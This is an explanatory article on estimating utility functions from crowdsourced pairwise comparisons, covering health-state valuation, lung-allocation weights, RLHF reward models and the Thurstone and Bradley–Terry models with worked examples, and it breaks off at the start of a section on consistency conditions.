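# Learning a utility function from crowdsourced pairwise comparisons of outcomes in different contexts

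## What is compared and what is learned

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two outcomes is better. An outcome may be a state of affairs, such as the number of years a patient has left, or a piece of work, such as an answer from an AI system. To learn how people value many outcomes, researchers collect comparisons from large numbers of annotators, who are paid workers or volunteers, often online. The researchers then use a statistical procedure to estimate a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that people prefer. If the procedure works, the numbers reproduce the annotators' choices and predict choices between outcomes that nobody has compared yet.

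Consider a patient whose treatment could end in one of three ways:

- A: five more years of life, with pain every day
- B: three more years without pain
- C: one more pain-free year, spent at home

The patient could be a 35-year-old with children or an 88-year-old. An annotator might well choose A over B for the parent, who would see the children grow five years older, and B over A for the 88-year-old, even though the written outcomes are the same. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whether one utility function should cover both patients, and in working out what a procedure learns when the data don't record which patient the annotator had in mind.

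### Who collects comparisons

Health economists ask questions much like the one about A and B. They need a number for each health state to weigh a treatment that lengthens life against one that relieves pain. One common tool is the discrete choice experiment, which *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care* describes as a series of choices between alternatives in which the researcher systematically varies at least one attribute. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* adds length of life to the description of each health state, so its questions have the same form as the patient example.

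The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing out donated organs in the United States, has also used pairwise comparisons. It invited patients, professionals and the public to compare criteria for lung transplants two at a time. For each pair, such as medical urgency and survival after the operation, participants chose which should count for more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the answers of 196 people as weights. With the six groups of participants counted equally, priority for patients under 18 had the largest weight, at 22%, and efficiency in placing organs had the smallest, at 10%. The participants compared criteria rather than whole outcomes, but their pairwise judgments were still converted into numbers. The network's board approved a points system for lungs in December 2021,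 according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (2022).

AI developers collect comparisons in order to train their systems, by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads a request and two answers to it, and picks the better answer. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model, a utility function in the form of a neural network, which takes in a request *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number r(x, y). The developer then trains the AI system to give answers that score well. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, write this last step as a search, among the systems that stay close enough to the original one, for the system π with the largest value of

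Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) · r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the system gives answer *y* to request *x*. Most of the answers that come up during this training are ones that no annotator ever saw. The reward model even has to spread its score over the individual tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer, as *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) points out, although the annotators only ever judged answers whole.

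### Ordinal and cardinal utility

An ordinal utility function records only the order of a person's preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, describes a person who lists the alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. The function can assign any numbers to the rows, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C for the younger patient, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. The list exists only if the annotator can rank every pair and the rankings are transitive, meaning that an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

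Utility numbers do not measure pleasure, though economists once thought they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the change to Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that social scientists should use only rankings because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure.

In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the differences between utilities also have meaning. The usual analogy is temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but the larger of two temperature rises is the same on both scales. One way to find a cardinal scale is to assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, then ask the annotator to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If the annotator finds the two equally good at p = 0.6, then B has utility 0.6, and the difference between B and C is 1.5 times the difference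 between A and B. The scale still can't show how many times as good A is as B, because the choice of zero was arbitrary. The method also requires more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, since the annotator's preferences between gambles must satisfy additional conditions.

Health economists often ask people to trade years of life instead of probabilities. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, a person who finds ten years with frequent headaches as good as seven years without them gives life with headaches a utility of 0.7. By the same arithmetic, an annotator who cannot choose between A and B values a year in daily pain at 0.6 of a pain-free year, if every year counts equally.

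Many uses of a utility function require knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. AI developers maximize average utility across requests, so a large gain on one request can outweigh small losses on several others, depending on the sizes of the gain and the losses. A doctor choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one also needs to know how much better or worse the possible outcomes are. But each comparison in the data shows only which outcome someone chose.

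### Why people compare instead of rating

The obvious alternative to pairwise comparison is to ask people to rate each outcome directly, say from 0 to 100. This seems as if it should always be better, because ratings give the order of the outcomes as well as scores that can't be recovered from the order alone.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested that argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers (what fraction of the box does this circle fill?) or to compare pairs (which circle fills more of its box?). They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. People who had given numbers got 18% of the circle comparisons wrong, against 6% for people who compared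 directly. For distances between cities, the error rates were 46% and 17%. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. Apparently people do not compare two things by first rating each one.

Five of those tasks have right answers, unlike the choice between A and B. The other two, rating taglines for a product and rating the relevance of search results, are closer to questions of value. For these, the researchers could measure only how often people disagreed with one another. Comparing reduced disagreement only slightly, from 31% to 29% for taglines and from 27% to 22% for relevance.

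*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on matters of taste. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, each rating 50 of them from 1 to 5 and also comparing them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from ratings (0.697), on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. This is probably because one expert's 4 is another's 3, while comparisons don't depend on how each expert uses the scale. The experts made about twelve comparisons for every rating, which would favor the comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced closer agreement when they equalized the number of judgments.

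The same study shows one drawback of comparisons. A ranking built from them has no fixed zero or unit, so Zhao and colleagues could not use it to tell whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. To put the categories on a common scale, they had to go back to the ratings on which the experts agreed. Health economists have the same problem. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, which set out to value health states for England, used time trade-offs alongside discrete choices because the trade-offs tie each state to fixed points at 1 and 0, while the choices yield only relative values. But people find the trade-offs hard, and some give answers that contradict each other or assign every health state the same value.

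A comparison also doesn't record how strong a preference is. By the arithmetic above, an annotator who picks B over A shows that they value a year in daily pain at less than 0.6 of a pain-free one, but the value could be 0.59 or 0.05. Whitfill and Slocum show how this affects the training of AI systems, using an example with two systems and three requests. The first system avoids a dangerous medical error on one request, a gain they put at 100. The second writes with slightly better style on the other two, a gain of 0.2 each. If only the choice on each request is counted, the second system wins two to one. They also prove that no procedure using only ordinal comparisons can pick the most preferred available system for every possible set of preferences.

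The strength of a preference can be partly inferred from how often one outcome beats another. The Bradley–Terry model treats an outcome that wins 95% of the time as further ahead than one that wins 60% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so the two faults would look equally serious. They propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected over 25,000 such sums from five annotators, who said that naming a price made each question take roughly 6 to 10% longer. A system trained on the sums then predicted unseen sums with an average squared error about 56% lower than a system trained on choices. The test favoured the first system, because only that system had been trained on the kind of answer being predicted, and no real money changed hands.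 Still, the result suggests that annotators can report something about the strength of their preferences that their choices leave out.

### Three senses of context

Context here means anything, other than the two outcomes themselves, that affects which one the annotator chooses. It includes three things that need to be treated differently.

One kind of context is the situation stated in the question, such as the patient's age and children. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives an everyday example: whether someone prefers coffee to beer depends on whether the drink comes with breakfast cereal or after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon. Economists handle this by including the situation in the outcome. "Five years with pain, for a parent of 35" and "five years with pain, at 88" become separate outcomes, each with its own utility, so the patient's three outcomes become six.

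Another kind of context is the way the question is asked, including the wording, which outcome comes first, and whether C is also on the screen while the annotator chooses between A and B. Economists usually assume that preferences do not depend on such things, an assumption that the chapter calls "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization". If these details were also made part of the outcome, so that "A when B is the alternative" and "A when C is the alternative" were different outcomes, no set of choices could ever conflict with any other, and saying that someone has a utility function would not rule out any choice they might make. The philosopher John Broome proposed to prevent this by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By that rule, the description of an outcome should include the patient's age but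 not the position of A on the screen.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked about them. If they are right, there may be no settled utility function behind people's answers for a poorly posed question to distort.

The last sense is the annotator's own circumstances. A nurse, a parent and a person with chronic pain can read the same description of a patient and weigh it differently. In the lung exercise, when members of the general public weighed survival after the transplant against urgency on the waiting list, they gave survival 64% of the weight, while professionals at transplant hospitals gave it 44%. Staff of organ procurement organizations ranked priority for people who had donated an organ first of the six criteria, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. The participants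 were volunteers, and Alcorn warns that the exercise was not an opinion survey, so these gaps can't be used to estimate the size of the differences in the wider population.

Any of these becomes hidden context when it affects the answer but the learning procedure does not receive it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the usual methods of training AI systems on human rewards for treating preferences as static, complete and "acontextual". "Acontextual" is too strong for the stated situation, since r(x, y) takes the request as an input, but it is fair for the other two senses of context, because r(x, y) has no input for how the developer put the question or who answered it.

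### Disagreement and inconsistency

Two annotators disagree when they answer the same question differently, for example when one chooses A over B for the 88-year-old and the other chooses B over A. Each may have consistent preferences, described by their own utility function, but no single function reproduces both sets of answers.

An annotator is inconsistent when their own answers conflict. They might choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, all for the same patient, or choose A on Monday and B on Friday for the same question. No utility function reproduces those answers, even for that one person. Choosing A for the parent and B for the 88-year-old answers two different questions, so it is neither disagreement nor inconsistency.

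Hidden context makes these distinctions harder to draw. If the data omit the patient's age, the annotator who answered sensibly about both patients appears to have changed their mind. If the question mentions only "a patient", one annotator may imagine a young parent and another someone very old. The data may then contain a disagreement that might disappear if the two briefly discussed whom they had imagined.

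It matters whether a learning procedure treats conflicting answers as errors or as real differences in preference. The Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction*, an encyclopedia entry, describes early algorithms by Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen that treat a person's inconsistent choices as random departures from one "true" utility function. This assumption is at least coherent for a single person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) extends the idea of a true preference to a whole group. Its method jointly estimates the correct answer to every comparison and a table for each annotator, showing how often that person gives each answer when a given answer is correct. It then reduces each table to a reliability score between 0 and 1. This would be sensible if annotators were comparing the areas of circles. But if seven annotators in ten always chose the longer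 life and three always chose freedom from pain, the method would most likely rate the three as unreliable, even though all ten were consistent.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. When participants in the lung exercise weighed medical urgency against survival after the transplant, both patients and hospital professionals made some extreme judgments in each direction, but the averages leaned only moderately either way. People who all held moderate views would produce similar averages.

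## How a utility function is fitted to pairwise choices

### Building one by hand

In principle, a person could work out their own utility function without any statistics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a cardinal utility function exists for anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, and their proof shows how to construct it. The person sorts all the outcomes from worst to best by comparing pairs, then gives the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For every outcome in between, they find the gamble between the best and the worst that they consider exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best outcome in that gamble.

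A participant in the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, followed this recipe in a forum post to see where it breaks down. Listing every outcome is infeasible outside a toy problem, since some of the best outcomes may be ones that nobody has thought of. Sorting 1,000 outcomes takes at least about 8,500 comparisons to guarantee the right order (the post's figure of about 3,000 is too low). A patient person could make that many, but every answer has to be right, because after one wrong answer a sorting procedure can put an outcome in the wrong half of the list and never recheck it. The next step is to ask about gambles, such as whether someone would prefer a mushroom risotto for certain or a 90% chance of an ice cream sandwich and a 10% chance of a stubbed toe. The participant was halfway through setting this up on Mechanical Turk before concluding that nobody would have the patience for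 it.

The revised method did not require every answer to be correct. It modelled each answer as the result of a true utility plus random error, then found the utilities that best explained all the answers, including mistaken ones. Psychologists had modelled choices this way since the 1920s. A small neural network trained with this method recovered the correct order of a short list even when 10% of the choices were random.

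### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that people can give different answers when they compare the same two samples on different occasions. He supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, and that these impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around a typical value. In his model, a person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

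Applied to the patient from the previous section, this gives A (five years with daily pain) a typical value S_A and a spread σ_A, and likewise for B (three years without pain). The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. Thurstone saw two influences on r. Someone in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which pushes r up. Contrast pushes it down, because an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse.

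With three outcomes, this form of the model has five unknowns, even if r is the same for all pairs, and only three pairs from which to estimate them. Thurstone calculated that the problem first becomes solvable with five outcomes. His simplest version sets r to zero and makes all the spreads equal. The gap between two utilities, measured in units of that common spread, is then √2 times the normal score of the observed proportion. If 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the normal score is 0.52 and the gap is 0.74.

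### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a slightly different formula in 1952. According to Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, the idea goes back at least to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. In terms of utilities, it is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)),

which is the same as saying that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal u_A − u_B. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

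The curve is so close to Thurstone's that the choice between them rarely matters. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that the two models give very similar results in applications. Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C (one pain-free year at home) 80% of the time. The simplest version of Thurstone's model then predicts that they will choose A over C 91% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 90%. The predictions differ more when people are nearly unanimous. If both proportions were 90%, Thurstone's version would predict that about five people in a thousand would choose C over A, while Bradley–Terry would predict twelve.

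The randomness in the choices may come from within each annotator or from differences between annotators. Thurstone modelled a single observer whose judgments vary from one occasion to the next. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same Bradley–Terry formula from annotators who each have a fixed bias towards some answers and never waver, so that the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. A 70% preference for A may therefore mean that each person chooses A about 70% of the time, or that 70% of people always choose A. Thurstone thought his method could be extended from one observer to a group, provided that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of what they were judging. An annotator pool is split in this way if some of its members put freedom from pain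 above everything else.

### Fitting the patient example

Suppose 100 annotators answer each of the three questions about one patient. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 80 times, and A beats C 90 times. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make these answers as probable as possible. The usual way is to maximise the log-likelihood,

ℓ = Σ w_ij · ln P(i over j),

where w_ij is the number of times that annotators chose i over j. Here the sum has six terms, starting with 70 · ln P(A over B) + 30 · ln P(B over A).

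No pair of gaps reproduces all three proportions exactly. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85 and those of 80% are 1.39, which add up to 2.23, but the log-odds of 90% are 2.20. The likelihood is highest with a gap of 0.84 between A and B and 1.38 between B and C. Those gaps predict 69.8, 79.8 and 90.2 wins, each 0.2 away from the observed count.

Hunter describes a simple method for finding the maximum. It works with positive numbers γ = e^u, so that the probability of choosing A over B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). Start with all the γ equal, then repeatedly replace each one by

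γ_i ← W_i / Σ_j [ N_ij / (γ_i + γ_j) ],

where W_i is how often outcome i won and N_ij is how often annotators compared i with j. Rescale after each round so that the numbers add up to 1. A won 160 times, B 110 times and C 30 times, so after one round the values for A, B and C are 0.53, 0.37 and 0.10. After two rounds they are 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08, and they settle at 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. Their logarithms are the utilities. The likelihood rises with every round, whatever the starting values.

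The update uses only the total wins of each outcome and the number of comparisons for each pair, not which opponents an outcome beat. If the counts had been 80, 90 and 80 instead of 70, 80 and 90, the totals and the fitted utilities would have been the same, but the predictions would have been off by ten answers on every pair. It is therefore worth comparing the predictions with the counts after every fit.

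A single best fit doesn't always exist. If annotators compare outcomes only within two separate groups, their choices don't determine how the utilities in one group compare with those in the other. If nobody ever chooses C, the likelihood keeps rising as C's utility falls and never reaches a maximum. Neither case can occur if, for every way of splitting the outcomes into two groups, annotators chose an outcome from each group over one from the other at least once. Hunter gives this condition, which Lester Ford found in 1957.

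The model can also predict choices between two options that nobody compared. Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four versions of a food product, with 372 comparisons but none between the third and fourth versions. The fitted values for those two are 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that tasters would prefer the third version 62% of the time. For the pairs that tasters did compare, its predictions differ from the results by no more than chance would explain. Bradley says the model usually fits data on food and consumer products, and that when it fails, one of the products often has a characteristic that the others lack.

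A utility function can fit pooled answers well and still hide disagreement between the people who gave them. In Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. When the two judges' results are combined, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons out of 20, which gives no evidence that the diets differ. Fitting each judge separately shows that they disagreed, and chance would produce a disagreement this large less than 2% of the time.

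If the answers are independent, the standard error of each gap between the numbers for the patient is about 0.2. That is small enough to be sure of the order of A, B and C, but not to be sure that B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B.

### What the answers leave undetermined

Adding 10 to all three utilities changes no gap, and so no prediction. That is harmless as long as there is only one patient. When the learning procedure also receives the context, it can add a different constant in each context. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a short proof of this for AI training. For a reward model r(x, y) and any function f of the request alone,

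r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

gives exactly the same choice probabilities. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, training a reward model is logistic regression on differences in reward, and only differences within a request supervise it.

The fitted utilities can't be compared between people, because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities fits the data just as well. Suppose the utilities for a 35-year-old parent are 2.22 for A, 1.38 for B and 0 for C, and those for an 88-year-old are 0.6, 1.0 and 0. On these numbers, five painful years for the parent have a higher utility than three pain-free years for the 88-year-old. Adding 50 to each of the 88-year-old's utilities would reverse that comparison without changing the fit. A hospital that used these numbers to decide which of the two should get the only available treatment would be basing its decision on an arbitrary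 constant.

The unit of utility can also differ between patients, because both models set it by the size of the random error. If annotators answer more carefully about the parent than about the 88-year-old, the parent's utility gaps will be larger even if the preferences are equally strong. A gap of 2 for one patient and 1 for the other shows that annotators chose more reliably for the first, but we need a further assumption to conclude that they cared more.

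The missing constant matters much less for training AI systems. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that adding f(x) doesn't change which system is best under the usual training objective, which limits how far the system may move from the original. Training only involves choosing among answers to the same request, so it doesn't require comparing the value of a good poem with that of a good recipe.

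To put the two patients on one scale, a researcher has to ask questions that compare outcomes across them, such as whether it is better for the parent to live five more years in pain or for the 88-year-old to live three more years without it. If 80 annotators in 100 choose the parent, the gap between those two outcomes is 1.39, which determines the missing constant. The result still depends on the random error being equally large in all three kinds of question. Annotators also have to weigh one person's life against another's, which they didn't have to do when comparing outcomes for a single patient. Some may refuse, or answer on grounds of fairness that have little to do with how good each outcome is.

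Sun and colleagues also recommend spanning comparisons for AI training, but for a different reason. Two answers to the same request are often about equally good, and annotators often misjudge such pairs. Answers to different requests tend to be further apart in utility, so the error rate should fall. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and 77.8% when the variance of the answers' utilities is four times as large. This reasoning depends on annotators already sharing a scale that covers both an answer to a medical question and a limerick, and on larger gaps on that scale making the choice easier. If people find such comparisons strange, errors could easily increase.

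### Gambles as a check on the scale

Fitted utilities look cardinal, but they are based on answers that contain no information about gambles. When the patient's fitted values are rescaled so that C is 0 and A is 1, B is 0.62. If these were utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, an annotator would find B exactly as good as a 62% chance of A with a 38% chance of C. The fitted values instead reflect how reliably people choose, and people can be very reliable about trivial differences, as Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake showed.

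Offering annotators a gamble can test whether the fitted gaps hold for risky choices. Suppose an annotator is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C. On a scale where A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, B's utility is 0.75. The gap between B and C is then three times the gap between A and B, but in the fitted utilities it was only 1.6 times as large. For a decision about a risky treatment, 0.75 is the relevant utility for B.

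In health economics this method is called the standard gamble. In the usual form, described in YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a person chooses between living in a health state for a number of years and taking a treatment that brings either full health for the same period or immediate death. The risk of death is varied until the person is indifferent. The method assumes that people follow expected utility theory, including its independence axiom (mixing two options with the same third outcome should not reverse the preference between them). Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) tested this assumption in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*. They compared the standard gamble with another set of questions about risk that should produce the same scale if people follow the theory, and found that the two scales differed. Gambles therefore determine a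 cardinal scale only for people who treat risk as the theory requires, and many people apparently don't.

Sun and colleagues think AI developers can mostly do without the scale of the utilities. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, not predict how often people choose each one. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins or loses and using its score as the reward. This works for picking one answer from a list, but the sizes of the gaps between scores matter when training maximises average reward across requests.

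### Outcomes that nobody has compared

So far, each outcome has had its own utility, estimated from its own comparisons. This is practical when there are few outcomes and many answers. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI systems. There, 130 systems took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. But in data for training reward models, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. Even the best possible method needs a number that grows like N log N. Without something else to connect the answers, each is linked only to the one it was compared with, so Ford's condition fails.

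The researcher describes each outcome by measurable properties, called features, and learns how much each feature counts, instead of learning a separate number for each outcome. A linear utility is a weighted sum of features, u = w₁·(years) + w₂·(pain) + …. The statistician A. Springall fitted Bradley–Terry models of this kind in 1973. Reward models are a more elaborate version, in which a neural network turns the text of a request and an answer into a long list of numbers and then into a single score.

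The weights and the predictions for new outcomes depend on the choice of features. Suppose we fit weights to the patient's utility gaps, ignoring that C is spent at home. If pain is a yes-or-no feature, each year of life adds 0.69 to the utility and pain subtracts 0.54, however long it lasts. If the feature is instead the number of years in pain, a year of life still adds 0.69 and each painful year subtracts 0.11. Both versions reproduce the fitted gaps exactly, so we can't tell from the original answers which is right. But for a choice between ten years with pain and eight without, the yes-or-no version predicts that 70% of annotators would choose the longer life, and the other version predicts 58%. If being at home also gets a weight, there are three weights to find from two gaps, so even the weights on the original features are no longer uniquely determined.

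Features don't supply the missing constant for each context either. A feature that depends only on the context, such as the patient's age, has the same value for A, B and C, so it cancels out of every comparison and its weight could be anything. A neural network will still return a number for each patient, but the comparisons don't determine how one patient's number compares with another's.

### When a linear utility can be learned

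In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) give the most systematic account of what can be learned from pairwise comparisons about a utility function that is a weighted sum of features. They assume m known features, each between 0 and 1, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They distinguish predicting which of two outcomes has the higher true utility from recovering the weights themselves. Knowing how people trade years against pain requires recovering the weights.

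Prediction is easy when the answers contain no errors. Each answer places the weights on one side of a plane, and the number of answers needed grows only in proportion to m and to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable rate of prediction errors.

This guarantee no longer holds when the answers contain random errors of the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone kind. If the questions are all near-ties, the answers are close to coin flips, and the number of answers needed can grow exponentially in 1/ε. Ge and colleagues show that prediction becomes efficient again if the outcomes are spread reasonably evenly over the feature space, so that near-ties are not too common.

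Recovering the weights can be impossible even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that in every question one option offers both more years of life and less pain. Every annotator chooses that option, however they weigh years against pain, so their answers contain no information about the trade-off, no matter how many are collected.

Errors in the answers can help in estimating the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better option wins more often when its utility lead is larger, so win rates of 60% on one question and 95% on another give information about the weights that unanimous answers would not. With enough variety in the questions, the error in the estimated weights shrinks like √(m/n), where n is the number of answers. However, all of the extra information depends on assuming the right curve between utility gaps and percentages. In slides on the same work, Ge and colleagues say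 that some noise models can help with learning, and then ask which model to use.

Learning the weights is much easier when the researcher can choose the questions. If the answers contain no errors, a kind of binary search can find the weights, with each question roughly halving the remaining possibilities for one weight. The number of questions grows like m · log(√m/ε), where ε is now the acceptable distance from the true weights. For ten features and an ε of 0.01, this is roughly a hundred questions. If the answers contain errors, the method repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Near a tie, this requires many repetitions, and telling a 52.5% preference from an even split takes about 1,600 answers. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the total number of answers remains manageable.

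One practical objection is that the method requires invented outcomes with exactly specified features, and Ge and colleagues concede that questions about them may not make sense to anyone. Another is that it needs repeated answers with independent errors, but a person asked the same question forty times will remember their earlier answers. Asking forty different people avoids this, but if they really disagree, their majority answer is a vote rather than an estimate of one person's preference, and repeating the question only makes the count of that vote more precise.

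### When the model is wrong

All of this supposes that a true utility function exists and that answers follow the assumed curve. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the fit means when they don't. They start from the proportions themselves: for every context and every pair, how often people choose one outcome over the other. If p is the true proportion and q is the one predicted by the fitted utilities, then maximising the likelihood, with unlimited data, is the same as minimising the average over all comparisons of

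p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two proportions agree and grows as they move apart. So the fitted model is the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to how people choose, and it is exact if their choices follow a Bradley–Terry model.

The best fit depends on how often people compared each pair, because pairs that come up more often count for more. Suppose people compare each pair 100 times, and A beats B 70 times and B beats C 80 times, but A beats C only 60 times. The best fit predicts 57%, 67% and 73% for these pairs, missing each observed proportion by 13 points. If people instead compare A and C a thousand times, and 60% still choose A, the prediction for A over B drops from 57% to 51%, even though the observed proportions are the same for every pair.

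Collecting more answers doesn't remove the error that arises when people's choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that followed the model and choices that didn't, with the same best-fitting utilities in both cases. As the number of answers rose from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted utilities approached those best-fitting values in both cases. The average error in the predicted proportions fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't.

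The forum post's toy experiment has the same limit. Its author also trained the network on choices that formed a loop, with X chosen over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and it gave those outcomes nearly equal utilities. Near-equal utilities can mean that people can't tell the outcomes apart, or that they have strong preferences that no utility function can express. The author took the result as a good sign, since outcomes that people confuse may well be about equally good. But if 80% of people made each choice in the loop, the best fit would also give all three outcomes the same utility and predict an even split on every pair. One reader suggested using the Hodge decomposition, which splits a set of pairwise preferences into a part that comes from a utility function and a cyclic part, so that a researcher can see how large the cyclic part is.

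Even when the model is right, some sets of comparisons teach more than others. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to the margin, which is the size of the utility gaps, and to connectivity, which is how well the compared pairs tie all the outcomes together. With wide margins, a moderate error in the utilities doesn't change the order. Connectivity is low when, say, a hundred outcomes fall into two clusters and only one pair links them, because any error in that link shifts every prediction from one cluster to the other. Their guarantee has the form

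accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

for whichever k gives the best bound. The complexity term shrinks as answers accumulate. For linear utilities, connectivity measures how much the compared pairs vary in the feature direction where they vary least, which is the same variety that Ge and colleagues needed to recover the weights.

Wide gaps make the order easy to learn but make their size hard to estimate. People choose nearly unanimously when the gap is wide, so a small error in the proportion means a large error in the gap. A 98% preference corresponds to a gap of 3.9 and a 99% preference to 4.6. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between answers of fairly similar quality if the aim is to recover the rewards themselves.

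Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general requests from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

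The two datasets that focus on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, have decent margins but poor connectivity to the test requests, and they score lowest. SHP scores higher despite its narrow margins. This fits the theory, but four datasets can't establish much. PKU-SafeRLHF scores slightly higher than HH-RLHF even though it has about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback was tested on its own kind of request, which gave it an advantage. The "correct" answers in the test also came from another reward model, so accuracy measures agreement with that model rather than directly with people.

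Their analysis gives developers one warning sign to look for before fitting anything. The Bradley–Terry model is safe if, within each context, each pair could have been made by drawing the preferred answer at random from a set of good answers and the rejected one at random from a separate set of bad answers. Some dataset builders instead create the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. The two answers are then closely tied, and a single score for each may not be able to reproduce the choices between them.

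## Consistency conditions the comparisons must satisfy

A fitting procedure returns utilities for any set of answers, even if no utility function can represent them. For one to exist, the answers must satisfy certain conditions. Weak conditions guarantee only a ranking of outcomes, while stronger ones also guarantee that differences in utility predict how often people will choose one outcome over another.

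### When a ranking exists

An ordinal utility function exists only if the annotator can rank every pair of outcomes (completeness) and the rankings are transitive. With finitely many outcomes, these conditions are also sufficient, because we can set each outcome's utility to the number of outcomes it is at least as good as. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) calls a decision-maker rational exactly when such a function exists.

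Most comparison data can't test completeness. *Extracting preference relations from data* points out that a forced choice makes the answers complete by construction. An annotator who has no idea how to weigh five years with daily pain against three years without it still has to choose one.

Transitivity can be tested, but a test with only three outcomes is weak. The three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers, and only two form a loop, so an annotator who answers by coin flip passes 75% of the time. With five outcomes, that falls to 12%. Checking every triple is enough, because when an annotator has compared every pair without ties, any longer loop implies a loop of three. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting these loops in 1940, and Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, describe the count as still a standard test.

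### From single answers to percentages

Transitivity as defined so far doesn't apply to percentages, such as 70% of annotators choosing A over B. Several extensions cover this case, and they differ in how often annotators must choose A over C, given how often they choose A over B and B over C.

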